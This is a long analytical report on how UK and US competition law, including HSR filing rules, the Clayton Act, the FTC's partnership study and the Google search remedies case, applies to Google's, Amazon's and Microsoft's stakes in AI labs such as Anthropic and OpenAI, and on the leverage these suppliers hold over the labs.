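The CMA's revised guidance of October 2025 made its approach to jurisdiction somewhat clearer, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*. In January 2026 the government proposed to change the law itself. The CMA can currently consider almost anything when it assesses influence or calculates a share of supply, and businesses complained that they couldn't predict which deals it would review.

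The government proposed a fixed set of measures for the share of supply, such as value, price, quantity and number of workers. It also proposed a closed list of factors for assessing control, which would apply to both material influence and de facto control, according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. In *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supports the vast majority of the wider package.

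These changes would probably not have stopped the CMA from investigating the AI partnerships. The proposed list includes "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", which is broad enough to cover computing contracts and convertible notes. It also includes access to confidential strategic information, which an investor could easily obtain through consultation rights like those Amazon and Google had. *Refining the UK competition regime*, a Macfarlanes article reprinted by Mondaq, also concludes that the CMA would still have had grounds to open its AI inquiries.

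Another factor on the list is a holding of 15% or more of a company's shares or votes, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. If the final law counts nonvoting shares, an investor could meet that factor without any votes. Google's contractual cap would keep its stake just below 15%, but Amazon's would cross that threshold if Amazon waived its conversion limit and converted all its notes.

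The proposals are not yet law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, and that the bill's aims include clearer jurisdiction tests. Keir Starmer's government, which ran the consultation, has since left office. At the end of October 2026 officials were still analysing responses to the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* and had published no outcome.

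## US merger law and the Federal Trade Commission's study

In the United States, an investor has to report a large share purchase in advance only if the shares let it vote for directors. Google therefore probably did not have to report the $10 billion of Class N stock it bought at Anthropic's listing. If it had bought Class A shares on Nasdaq instead, it would almost certainly have had to report once its holding passed about $134 million, or roughly 0.01% of the company.

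An unreported purchase can still be illegal, because a separate law prohibits stakes that harm competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce both laws.

### Which purchases companies must report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the buyer and the target to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before certain large acquisitions. They must then wait, normally for 30 days (Lewis Rice, *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026*, 2026). The agency that takes the case can extend the wait by asking for more documents.

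Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) gives the main threshold as $133.9 million. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, only companies above a certain size have to file, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft are far above that size. The threshold applies to the investor's total holding after the purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026), so an investor can't avoid it by buying in small pieces.

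For shares, the threshold counts only voting securities, which let the holder vote for directors now or after conversion. Delaware law gives Class N holders an occasional class vote, but that doesn't make their shares voting securities.

| What the investor buys | At purchase | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares, such as Anthropic's Class A | File and wait if above the threshold | Further purchases may need new filings |
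| Shares that can never vote for directors | No filing | No filing |
| Notes or shares that convert into voting stock | No filing at any price | File and wait before converting, if above the threshold |
| Notes that convert only into nonvoting stock, such as Amazon's | No filing | No filing |

Section 802.31 of Title 16 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* (1978), exempts acquisitions of convertible securities from premerger filing, whatever the securities are worth. Section 801.32, *Conversion and acquisition*, treats the later conversion as a separate acquisition, so the investor has to file and wait before it takes the new shares. The waiting period starts when the investor files, and the company issuing the shares has 15 days to file its own notice.

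Class N stock is hard to classify because it becomes voting stock only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. FTC staff might treat it as nonvoting or as convertible, but the original purchase requires no filing either way.

An investor can't avoid these rules by holding nonvoting shares and controlling the board by contract. The FTC (2001) advised informally that nominally nonvoting convertible shares count as voting securities when the holder has a contractual right to name a majority of the directors. A lawyer who consulted the FTC (2012) put the threshold at half the board. Microsoft once had the right to name one director of OpenAI's nonprofit, which falls well short of that threshold.

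Some investors can still pay for their shares before filing. One lawyer's letter to the FTC describes preferred shares whose right to appoint directors would start after 60 days or, if a filing was necessary, when the waiting period ended. The lawyer thought the purchase itself needed no filing.

The Act also exempts voting stakes of up to 10% that an investor buys solely for investment. But since 1978 the FTC has treated competing with the company as inconsistent with that purpose, so Google and Amazon probably couldn't use this exemption to buy Anthropic's Class A shares.

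OpenAI's operating business was a limited liability company until October 2025. Buying into such a company generally requires a filing only if the buyer gets a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company dissolves. Microsoft's reported 49% was just under that level, though the full profit formula isn't public and the number may be a coincidence. Microsoft now owns stock in a corporation, which falls under different rules. If that stock carries even a minor vote for directors, a stake worth $135 billion would have needed a filing unless an exemption applied. The agencies keep filings confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft made one.

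### A $10 billion purchase

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of Class N stock at $83 a share, as Google did, and Anthropic later gives that stock voting rights.

1. The company receives 120.5 million shares. The price is about 75 times the main threshold, but the shares don't vote for directors, so there is no filing, fee or wait.
2. Two years later, Anthropic proposes a charter amendment that gives every Class N share one vote. The cloud company would pay nothing and own the same percentage as before, but it would now hold voting securities.
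3. The agencies would look at what the shares are worth by then. If the price has doubled, the company has to report a $20 billion holding. It pays a fee of $2.46 million, the rate for anything from $5.869 billion upwards in Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026).
4. The company can't receive its votes until the waiting period ends. Before then, the government can ask a court to block the change.

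Section 801.32 covers holders who convert their own securities, which is slightly different from a charter amendment. FTC staff would very probably treat an amendment as an acquisition too, since it gives the holder the same new power.

An amendment like this would affect everyone who holds Class N. Google and Amazon would each have to report their whole stake, so the agencies would learn in advance about any plan to give Anthropic's largest suppliers a vote. They would also learn if either company sold its block to a single buyer, because the buyer would get voting shares and have to file.

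The fine for not filing was $53,088 a day at the start of 2026, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026). That is about $19 million a year, which is very little next to a $10 billion stake. A lawsuit over the stake itself is a more serious risk.

### When a stake is illegal

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "the whole or any part" of another company's stock where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It applies to stakes of any size, including nonvoting stock, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. The government can sue over a deal that nobody had to report, or even one it reviewed and allowed.

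Unreported deals are common among large technology companies. In the FTC's staff report on the AI stakes, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the agency's technologists describe an earlier study which found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft completed 616 acquisitions in about a decade without having to report them. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but were exempt or otherwise didn't require a filing.

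The closest precedent for the cloud companies' stakes is probably du Pont's stake in General Motors. Du Pont, a chemical company, bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it finishes and fabrics for its cars. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake violated Section 7 because du Pont had used it to win General Motors' business. The Court allowed the suit even though it came thirty years after the purchase, whereas the UK authority has four months to act. The trial judge then tried to let du Pont keep the shares without their votes, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered it to sell them.

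The 1961 ruling suggests that removing an investor's votes isn't always enough. The comparison with Anthropic is far from exact, though, because Amazon and Google never had votes there and Anthropic buys computing from both and from others.

Section 7 has an exception for passive investors who buy stock "solely for investment" and don't use it "by voting or otherwise" to lessen competition. Having no vote helps with only part of this test, because an investor could use its stake to lessen competition in other ways, such as by linking its money to a supply contract.

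An investor that competes with the company can still qualify for the exception. In 1979 a federal court allowed the financier Kirk Kerkorian, who controlled the film studio MGM, to own about a quarter of its rival Columbia. Kerkorian had agreed to limits on the stake, and the court accepted that he held it as an investment.

A cloud supplier would find it harder to show that it bought its shares solely for investment. FTC staff found that one cloud company listed a large commitment to buy cloud services first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn to build leading models itself. The staff thought internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one investor has argued publicly that different teams negotiated them.

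So the exception probably doesn't protect Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though no court has ruled on their stakes. To show that the stakes are illegal, the government would still have to prove that they are likely to harm competition in a particular market. It might not have to prove that the companies influence the labs. In 2005 a federal appeals court revived a case against Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that had large stakes in two competing milk processors and had given up its votes in one of them. The court reasoned that such stakes can reduce competition even without control or influence.

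The government's main difficulty would be showing a judge what competition the stake had removed, because Anthropic and Google sell competing models to many of the same business customers.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps in sales. The FTC and the Justice Department believe it also applies when a company places two different people on the boards as its representatives. FTC staff noted that one person sat on Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards at the same time for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The staff drew no legal conclusion, and the two companies competed much less then than they do now. In January 2025 the two agencies told a court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against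 OpenAI that resigning from a board doesn't necessarily end a Section 8 claim, and that a company can't avoid the law by using board observers. They took no position on whether Microsoft or OpenAI had broken it. Amazon and Google have no directors at Anthropic, so the ban has little bearing on their stakes.

### What the FTC found in its study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to provide their agreements, explain how much influence the investors had, and supply their own analyses of how the deals would affect competition. They sent material until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff report on 17 January 2025.

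The FTC conducted the study to gather facts. It did not clear the partnerships or rule on whether the investors controlled the labs, and its staff did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

The investors had large claims on the labs' profits and, in some cases, shares of their revenue. The staff cited a reported $92 billion cap, then still in force, on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI. Some of the companies had also recognised in internal documents that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, although others were less keen on the idea.

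At least one investor had consultation rights, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff thought such rights might let an investor influence a lab, but said the investors used them to varying degrees.

One contract's commercial restrictions in effect barred a lab from releasing a new model through its own service before it was available on its investor's cloud, or from keeping a much better model for its own customers. A clause like that gives an investor a say in the lab's product launches even if it holds no voting shares.

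The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investors' own cloud services. The FTC staff collected the amounts that the press had reported by January 2025, and the commitments have become much larger since.

| Partnership | Investment by January 2025 | Cloud commitment reported then | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Another $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
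| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Google's reported investment in Anthropic was smaller than the amount Anthropic had agreed to spend with Google. The investors also risked less than the headline amounts. One investor wrote that it could use the machines itself or rent them to someone else if its partner ran out of money.

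The partnerships also gave investors a lot of information. One investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and news about its customers, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some placed their engineers at the lab or hosted the lab's engineers, and one company called these employees its main way of transferring technical knowledge.

The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they usually wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it. The findings are hard to use because readers can't tell whether the restriction on product launches applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether the investor that received weekly revenue figures also had consultation rights. This overlap matters because one partnership with all of these terms would be more worrying than three that each have a few.

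### The concerns and the commissioners' disagreement

The staff identified three areas to watch. The first was access to scarce resources, especially computing power and skilled engineers. A cloud company with a stake in one lab might have a reason to supply that lab's competitors less generously. One investor admitted internally in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. Chips were generally scarce that year, so this isn't evidence that it deliberately withheld them.

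The staff also worried that labs would find it hard to leave their investors' clouds. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and seems to have still been moving some of its code 17 months later. This concern looks weaker than it did in 2025 because OpenAI and Anthropic now each use several suppliers, but Anthropic's fixed spending commitments have strengthened it in another way. Spread evenly over their terms, the commitments to Google and Amazon come to almost $28 billion a year, about 40% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

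The third concern was that investors could use a lab's confidential information to build competing products. This seems the best supported of the three, because the staff had documents in which investors discussed learning from their partners for that purpose. The contracts may have permitted this use, though, and a lab may reasonably accept some copying in exchange for computers it can't get elsewhere.

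All five commissioners voted to release the report, according to the FTC, but two objected to the section about these concerns. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff wrote that they couldn't assess the effects on competition. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

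Melissa Holyoak joined that dissent. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she also wanted to know whether contracts between cloud companies and labs might restrict free speech in consumer products. Lina Khan, who launched the study as FTC chair, thought it showed how partnerships could lock labs in and deprive start-ups of what they need.

Ferguson was right that the study can't support conclusions about harm. The staff had no evidence from the labs' other competitors or from customers, which a merger case would need. Without that evidence, the study also can't show that the partnerships are harmless. Ferguson didn't claim they were, and wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats".

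### What the agencies have done since

Ferguson became chair three days after the report came out. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. The FTC has announced no case against any of the three stakes. The Justice Department addressed Google's stake in Anthropic in its search monopoly case.

The study's findings are most likely to matter in the FTC's investigation of Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad antitrust inquiry into the company's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. Ferguson continued the inquiry, and by March 2025 the FTC was reportedly interested in why Microsoft had cut funding for some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. In February 2026, the agency was reportedly questioning Microsoft's competitors.

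The question about Microsoft's own projects is similar to an issue in the 2025 study, which reported that executives at one unnamed cloud company had agreed it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. If a large company drops its own product because it owns part of a competing lab, customers can lose a choice even if the company never influences the lab. But companies also drop products because they are expensive or bad, and Microsoft has since released models of its own. No complaint from the investigation appears to be public.

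The FTC's more visible recent work on AI labs concerns consumer harms and safety rather than ownership. Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September 2026, in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency then demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

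The White House would now have more influence over any decision to reopen the ownership question. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes a Supreme Court ruling that left the FTC as dependent on the president as the Justice Department is. The five commissioners who voted on the 2025 report came from both parties, and the president could not freely dismiss them at the time.

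Khan returned to the subject in the week of Anthropic's listing. Lichtenberg quotes her telling Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Anthropic had already acknowledged conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in its prospectus, calling them "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

The companies gave their main answer when the study began in 2024. Microsoft argued that partnerships between independent companies promote competition and speed up innovation. Google said it hoped the FTC would expose companies that lock in their cloud customers, which criticised Microsoft more than it defended Google's own stake. Neither answer addresses Khan's point about conflicts, since an independent lab can still depend on a supplier that competes with it. But a conflict of interest isn't illegal under Section 7 unless it is likely to reduce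 competition, and the FTC didn't try to prove that while Khan was in charge.

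## The proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic stake

In November 2024, the Justice Department asked the court in its internet search case against Google to make the company sell its shares in Anthropic. This is the only known US attempt to make a cloud company give up its stake in an AI lab. The department dropped the request less than four months later, and the court then refused the milder rule the department proposed instead.

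In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown alongside search results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine, which kept rivals from getting the users and data they needed to compete. The court then had to choose a remedy, and the treatment of AI investments changed at each stage of that process.

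| Stage | Google's existing AI stakes | New AI investments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of November 2024 | Sell within six months | Banned, or allowed only with government approval |
| Revised proposal of March 2025 | Keep | Allowed after 30 days' notice |
| Final judgment of December 2025 | Keep | No special rule |

### The November 2024 proposal

The Justice Department and a large group of states wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement and share search data with competitors. The department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) also proposed to bar Google from holding "any investment or interest in" a search rival, a search distributor or a "rival query-based AI product". Google would have had to disclose any such holdings and sell them within six months. Until then, it would have been barred from using them to discourage competing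 products.

Query-based AI products, such as chatbots, answer typed questions. The department thought they were the most likely long-term source of new competition in search. Claude is one of these products, and Mehta later named it with ChatGPT and Perplexity as chatbots that people use for information they once looked up through a search engine.

The department reasoned that opening the search market would achieve little if Google could buy into the companies most likely to enter it. It wrote that "Google's financial entanglements with current or future rivals risk compromising the proposed remedy". It expected such investments to stifle new competitors or give them less reason to challenge Google, and it listed both minority stakes and full acquisitions as dangers.

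This reasoning is weakest on how a shareholder without votes would make a lab compete less. Anthropic's managers gain nothing by protecting Google's search profits. They might avoid annoying Google if they hoped for more of its money, but that would result from their dependence on Google, not from its shares.

### Anthropic's objection

In February 2025 Anthropic asked to submit a written argument and witness statements for the April remedies hearing. In the filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, it argued that a "forced, expedited sale" could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money. It also warned of an "unjustified windfall" for larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini. An order meant to restrain Google could therefore have helped Google's AI business. According to the law firm Mintz (2025),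 Anthropic said this would create "the very injury to competition" that the government wanted to cure.

Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to sever its relationships with AI start-ups. Severing those relationships would involve more than selling shares. Anthropic had told the court that it was heavily committed to Google's and Amazon's chips, and the November proposal also required government approval for Google's collaborations with potential search competitors. If a cloud contract counted as a collaboration, Anthropic might have found it harder to get more computing power from Google.

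Anthropic said the proposal surprised it because Google's AI investments "were never part of this case". The government replied that it had raised the possibility of a forced split in October 2024. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reports that the government accepted a written argument from Anthropic but opposed Brown's testimony because too little time remained to question Brown and collect documents. Both complaints seem fair, since the investments had played no part in the finding against Google and Anthropic had waited about four months to respond.

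The figures for Google's 14% stake and 15% cap also come from these filings. The numbers were redacted in the public versions, but Siegler writes in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* that Anthropic's lawyers sent *The New York Times* an unredacted copy.

### Advance notice instead of a sale

The Justice Department withdrew the demand for a sale on 7 March 2025. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered for the hearing showed that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", but doesn't identify the evidence or the consequences. Anthropic's objections probably played some part, given the timing. A new administration had taken office in January, but a general softening towards Google doesn't explain the withdrawal well, because the department still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

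The department remained concerned about Google's "potential to use its sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies", so it asked for advance notice of new investments. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could keep its existing stakes.

The revised proposal would have required Google to notify the government at least 30 days before acquiring any interest in a company with a generative AI product, or starting or expanding a partnership with one. Google would have had to supply the information that an ordinary merger filing requires, and it could not have completed the deal until 30 days after supplying all of it. Deals that already needed a merger filing would have been exempt.

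The proposed notice rule would have closed most of the gap that nonvoting stock leaves in US merger law, because it set no minimum value and made no exception for shares without votes. If the rule had been in force, Google would almost certainly have had to notify the government of its later commitment of up to $40 billion and its $10 billion purchase at Anthropic's listing. Large new computing contracts would probably have counted as expanded partnerships. But notice would only have given the government information and time. To stop a deal, the government would still have had to sue and prove likely harm to competition.

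The department then told the court that Anthropic's evidence was moot, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Anthropic View Of Google Search Fix Is Now Moot*. Anthropic still had concerns about the notice rule, but Mehta denied its request to give input, Law360's *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* reports. So no one questioned Brown in court about the "grievous harm", and the judge never decided whether a sale would have caused it.

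Google opposed the notice rule at the hearing. The Justice Department answered in *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) that requiring notice was not a ban. It cited Google's expert, Lorin Hitt, who had testified that the generative AI market had plenty of capital and cloud computing without Google's.

Hitt's testimony complicated every side's argument. If labs can easily raise money elsewhere, a notice rule would do them little harm, and Anthropic had less reason to fear losing Google as an investor. But Google's capital would also give it less influence over the labs, and the department wanted notice because of that influence.

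### What the judge decided

Mehta rejected the notice rule on 2 September 2025, writing in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that it "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct". Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, and the court had not found any of its acquisitions or joint ventures illegal.

The opinion relies on a 1969 Supreme Court decision, *Zenith Radio*, under which a court can't bar future violations unrelated to the illegal acts it has found. It also cites the monopoly case against Microsoft, in which another judge refused to make Microsoft report a much wider range of investments. That judge called the idea "so far removed from any liability in this case" that its purpose was hard to understand.

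According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, Judge Mehta refused this and several other remedies for the broader reason that it was not enough for a practice to be one that merely "could" prove anticompetitive later. In the passage on notice, he made the narrower point that AI investments had nothing to do with what Google had done wrong, but he did not say they were harmless.

Mehta never ruled on the sale because the government had withdrawn the proposal, but he would almost certainly have refused to order it. He declined to order a sale of Chrome because Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal restraints. Chrome was much more closely connected to the case than Anthropic was, since by the government's count more than 30% of searches go through it. Mehta also thought 30 days' notice was too remote from the violation, so he was unlikely to order Google to sell a stake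 in another company.

The court made rules about AI when the conduct resembled the original violation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, bars Google from requiring phone makers to install Gemini if they want its app store. Google also can't pay them to refuse competing chatbots, and its distribution deals for AI products can last no more than a year. The judgment has no clause on AI stakes or notice of investments. It runs for six years from early February 2026.

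Anthropic could benefit from the judgment as a competitor of Google. The judgment requires Google to share some search data with approved companies that plan to compete in search, and its definition of a competitor includes makers of AI chatbots. The definition does not exclude companies that Google partly owns.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. The court is reviewing the liability ruling, the remedies ruling and the final judgment, according to a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government mainly objects that Google can still share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The two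 sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

An outside brief in the appeal argues that Google has used its search monopoly to expand into AI and that the remedy should reflect this, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But the reported demands of the government and the states concern payments for default placement, not stakes in labs.

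This appeal is very unlikely to revive the forced sale of the Anthropic shares, because the government dropped that proposal before the hearing. The notice rule has a slightly better chance of returning. If the appeals court decides that Mehta set too strict a standard, it could send the remedies back for reconsideration. Either side can also ask Mehta to modify the judgment while it is in force. If Google wins on liability, there will be no violation to remedy.

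### Why a stake without control was still at risk

On 19 November 2024, the UK's competition authority decided that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. The next day, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake. The two positions are compatible because the UK authority could review the partnership only if Google had gained some degree of control, while the US court already had power over Google because it had broken monopoly law. A monopoly remedy can restrict conduct that would otherwise be legal.

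The Justice Department therefore didn't have to show that Google controlled Anthropic or had broken the law by investing in it. Nonvoting terms help an investor show that it doesn't control a company, but they don't protect its stake from a court trying to undo a monopoly in another part of its business.

After Mehta's decision, the risk of a forced sale looks small. The government would have to connect the stake to the illegal conduct, for instance by proving that the monopolist kept its position by buying stakes in potential rivals. The du Pont case is a poor guide because du Pont's stake in General Motors was itself the violation.

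Judges have also been reluctant to break up technology companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have failed in all three of their recent attempts, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The latest failed in September 2026, when another judge refused to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the remedies in Google's two cases are too mild for its offences. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

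Amazon could in theory face a similar demand, since it is awaiting a monopolisation trial. But that case is about online retail, which has even less to do with Anthropic than search does.

### Whether Google's money helped a competitor

The main argument against the proposal is that a passive stake finances a competitor. Google's money helped pay for Claude, which competes with Gemini and to some extent with Google's search engine. A ban would have taken money from Anthropic without affecting Google's own AI business.

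That is a good argument against banning new investment but a weaker one against making Google sell the shares it already owns. The buyer would pay Google, and Anthropic would keep the money Google has already invested. Anthropic would lose only if the sale lowered the price at which it could sell new stock.

A forced sale might well have had that effect. Siegler valued Google's stake at about $8.6 billion in March 2025. Anthropic had just raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google would have had six months to sell more than twice as much stock as Anthropic had sold in that round.

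If this had cut Anthropic's $58 billion valuation before the new investment by 30%, raising $3.5 billion would have diluted existing shareholders by about 7.9% instead of 5.7%, which is a real loss but not obviously a "grievous" one.

The ban on new investment would have mattered much more. Google has put roughly $20 billion into Anthropic since then and has promised more. Hitt's testimony suggests that other investors might have replaced that money, and they were eager to invest by the time Anthropic listed. It is harder to say whether Google would have supplied as many chips to a lab it could not invest in.

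### Who could have bought the shares

Anthropic had already been through a smaller forced sale. In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold about 8% of the company for roughly $1.3 billion. Like Google's shares, these had no votes. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and the rest went mostly to financial firms. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply over the following year, so the sale did no lasting damage, but Google's stake was worth more than six times as much as FTX's.

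Similar funds could probably have bought Google's shares in pieces. Amazon or Microsoft could have afforded the whole block, but either purchase would have given another large cloud company the financial interest that worried the government. The government usually insists on approving the buyer in a forced sale, and it would presumably have rejected both. Anthropic could hardly have spent $8.6 billion on its own shares when it was raising less than half that to run the business.

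A sale could also have given a buyer votes that Google never had. If one outside buyer took the whole stake today, the shares would become voting stock with about 8.5% of the general vote, which is too little to matter while the founders agree.

It is unclear whether the preferred stock that Google held in 2025 would have gained votes in the same way. If so, the effect could have been larger than it would be now, because holders of voting preferred stock then elected a director, and a buyer with 14% of the company might have had a strong say in that choice. The sale might have replaced a nonvoting shareholder with one that could influence a board seat. Selling to many small buyers would have avoided this.

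A six-month sale would be far harder today. Google's stake was worth $147 billion at the offer price, nearly twice what Anthropic raised in the largest public offering on record. A court could instead let Google distribute the shares to its own stockholders, as du Pont did with its General Motors stock in the 1960s. That would need no buyer and would spread any votes among a very large number of people.

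## How an investor without votes can still influence a lab

Google and Amazon have no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but Anthropic depends on both for computing power, sales and money. An investor in that position can ask for something and hint at what might happen if the lab refuses. It may not need to ask, because the lab's managers know what it could do. Owning shares also changes the investor's own incentives, because a company has less to gain from beating a competitor it partly owns, even if it never tries to influence that competitor.

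### Computing power

A lab needs computers to train models and serve customers, and its suppliers decide who gets new machines first. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). These three contracts make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for.

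If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, it can leave its contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop the parts of Microsoft's contract that cover machines Microsoft never delivered.

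Minimum spending commitments make it expensive for Anthropic to leave a supplier that treats it poorly. It could move its work from Amazon to another cloud, but it would then be paying for both. This gives the supplier leverage over whatever the contracts leave open, such as machines beyond the agreed amount, early access to new chips and the terms of renewal. The commitments don't let a supplier withhold what it has promised, since a serious failure to deliver would free Anthropic from them and cost the supplier its guaranteed revenue. Anthropic redacted the prices and capacity figures in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't tell how much the contracts leave open.

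Lichtenberg reports that the prospectus warns that cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Microsoft, for example, supplies Anthropic but also owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, and Google needs its own chips for Gemini.

A supplier might do this without meaning to influence Anthropic. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late, as Sean notes. If Anthropic's machines also arrived late, it would be hard to tell an ordinary shortage from pressure.

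Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also reach Anthropic through other companies. Broadcom, which worked with Google on several generations of TPUs, is leasing TPU capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and others between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. A problem with TPUs could therefore affect several of Anthropic's contracts at once.

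Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are much easier to leave. They cover up to $120.5 billion of computing, but Zinner reports that after early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. That frees Anthropic from a long commitment, but SpaceXAI could also withdraw machines that Anthropic needs. A supplier with that right has more immediate leverage than Google or Amazon gets from its minimum, and doesn't need to own shares to use it.

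### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Sales through cloud marketplaces grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44%, or nearly $15 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

A cloud company that wanted to pressure Anthropic could raise its fee, promote its own models more prominently or take longer to offer a new version of Claude. It could also undercut Claude because, according to the prospectus, the arrangements give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

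Losing sales would hurt Anthropic more because its computing bills are fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts those bills with customers who can leave at any time. If the cloud companies steered a tenth of their Claude sales to other models, Anthropic would lose about 4.4% of its revenue, or about $3 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and would still owe its minimum payments.

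The cloud companies' power over these sales has limits. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic signs contracts directly with marketplace customers and pays the cloud a fee. Anthropic therefore knows who the customers are and could offer to serve them another way. Claude is also available on all three major clouds. If Google dropped it, some of Google's customers would probably buy it from Amazon or Microsoft, and Google would lose the fee and perhaps other business. But moving a company's data and software to another cloud is slow, so many customers would accept a small price rise or a short delay. Mild pressure is therefore more believable than a threat to stop selling Claude.

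### Credit

A lender has little say while the borrower pays on time. After a default, it can usually demand early repayment, refuse to lend more, charge more interest or seize whatever the borrower pledged as security. Often it instead agrees to overlook the default in return for something else it wants, which gives it influence it didn't have before.

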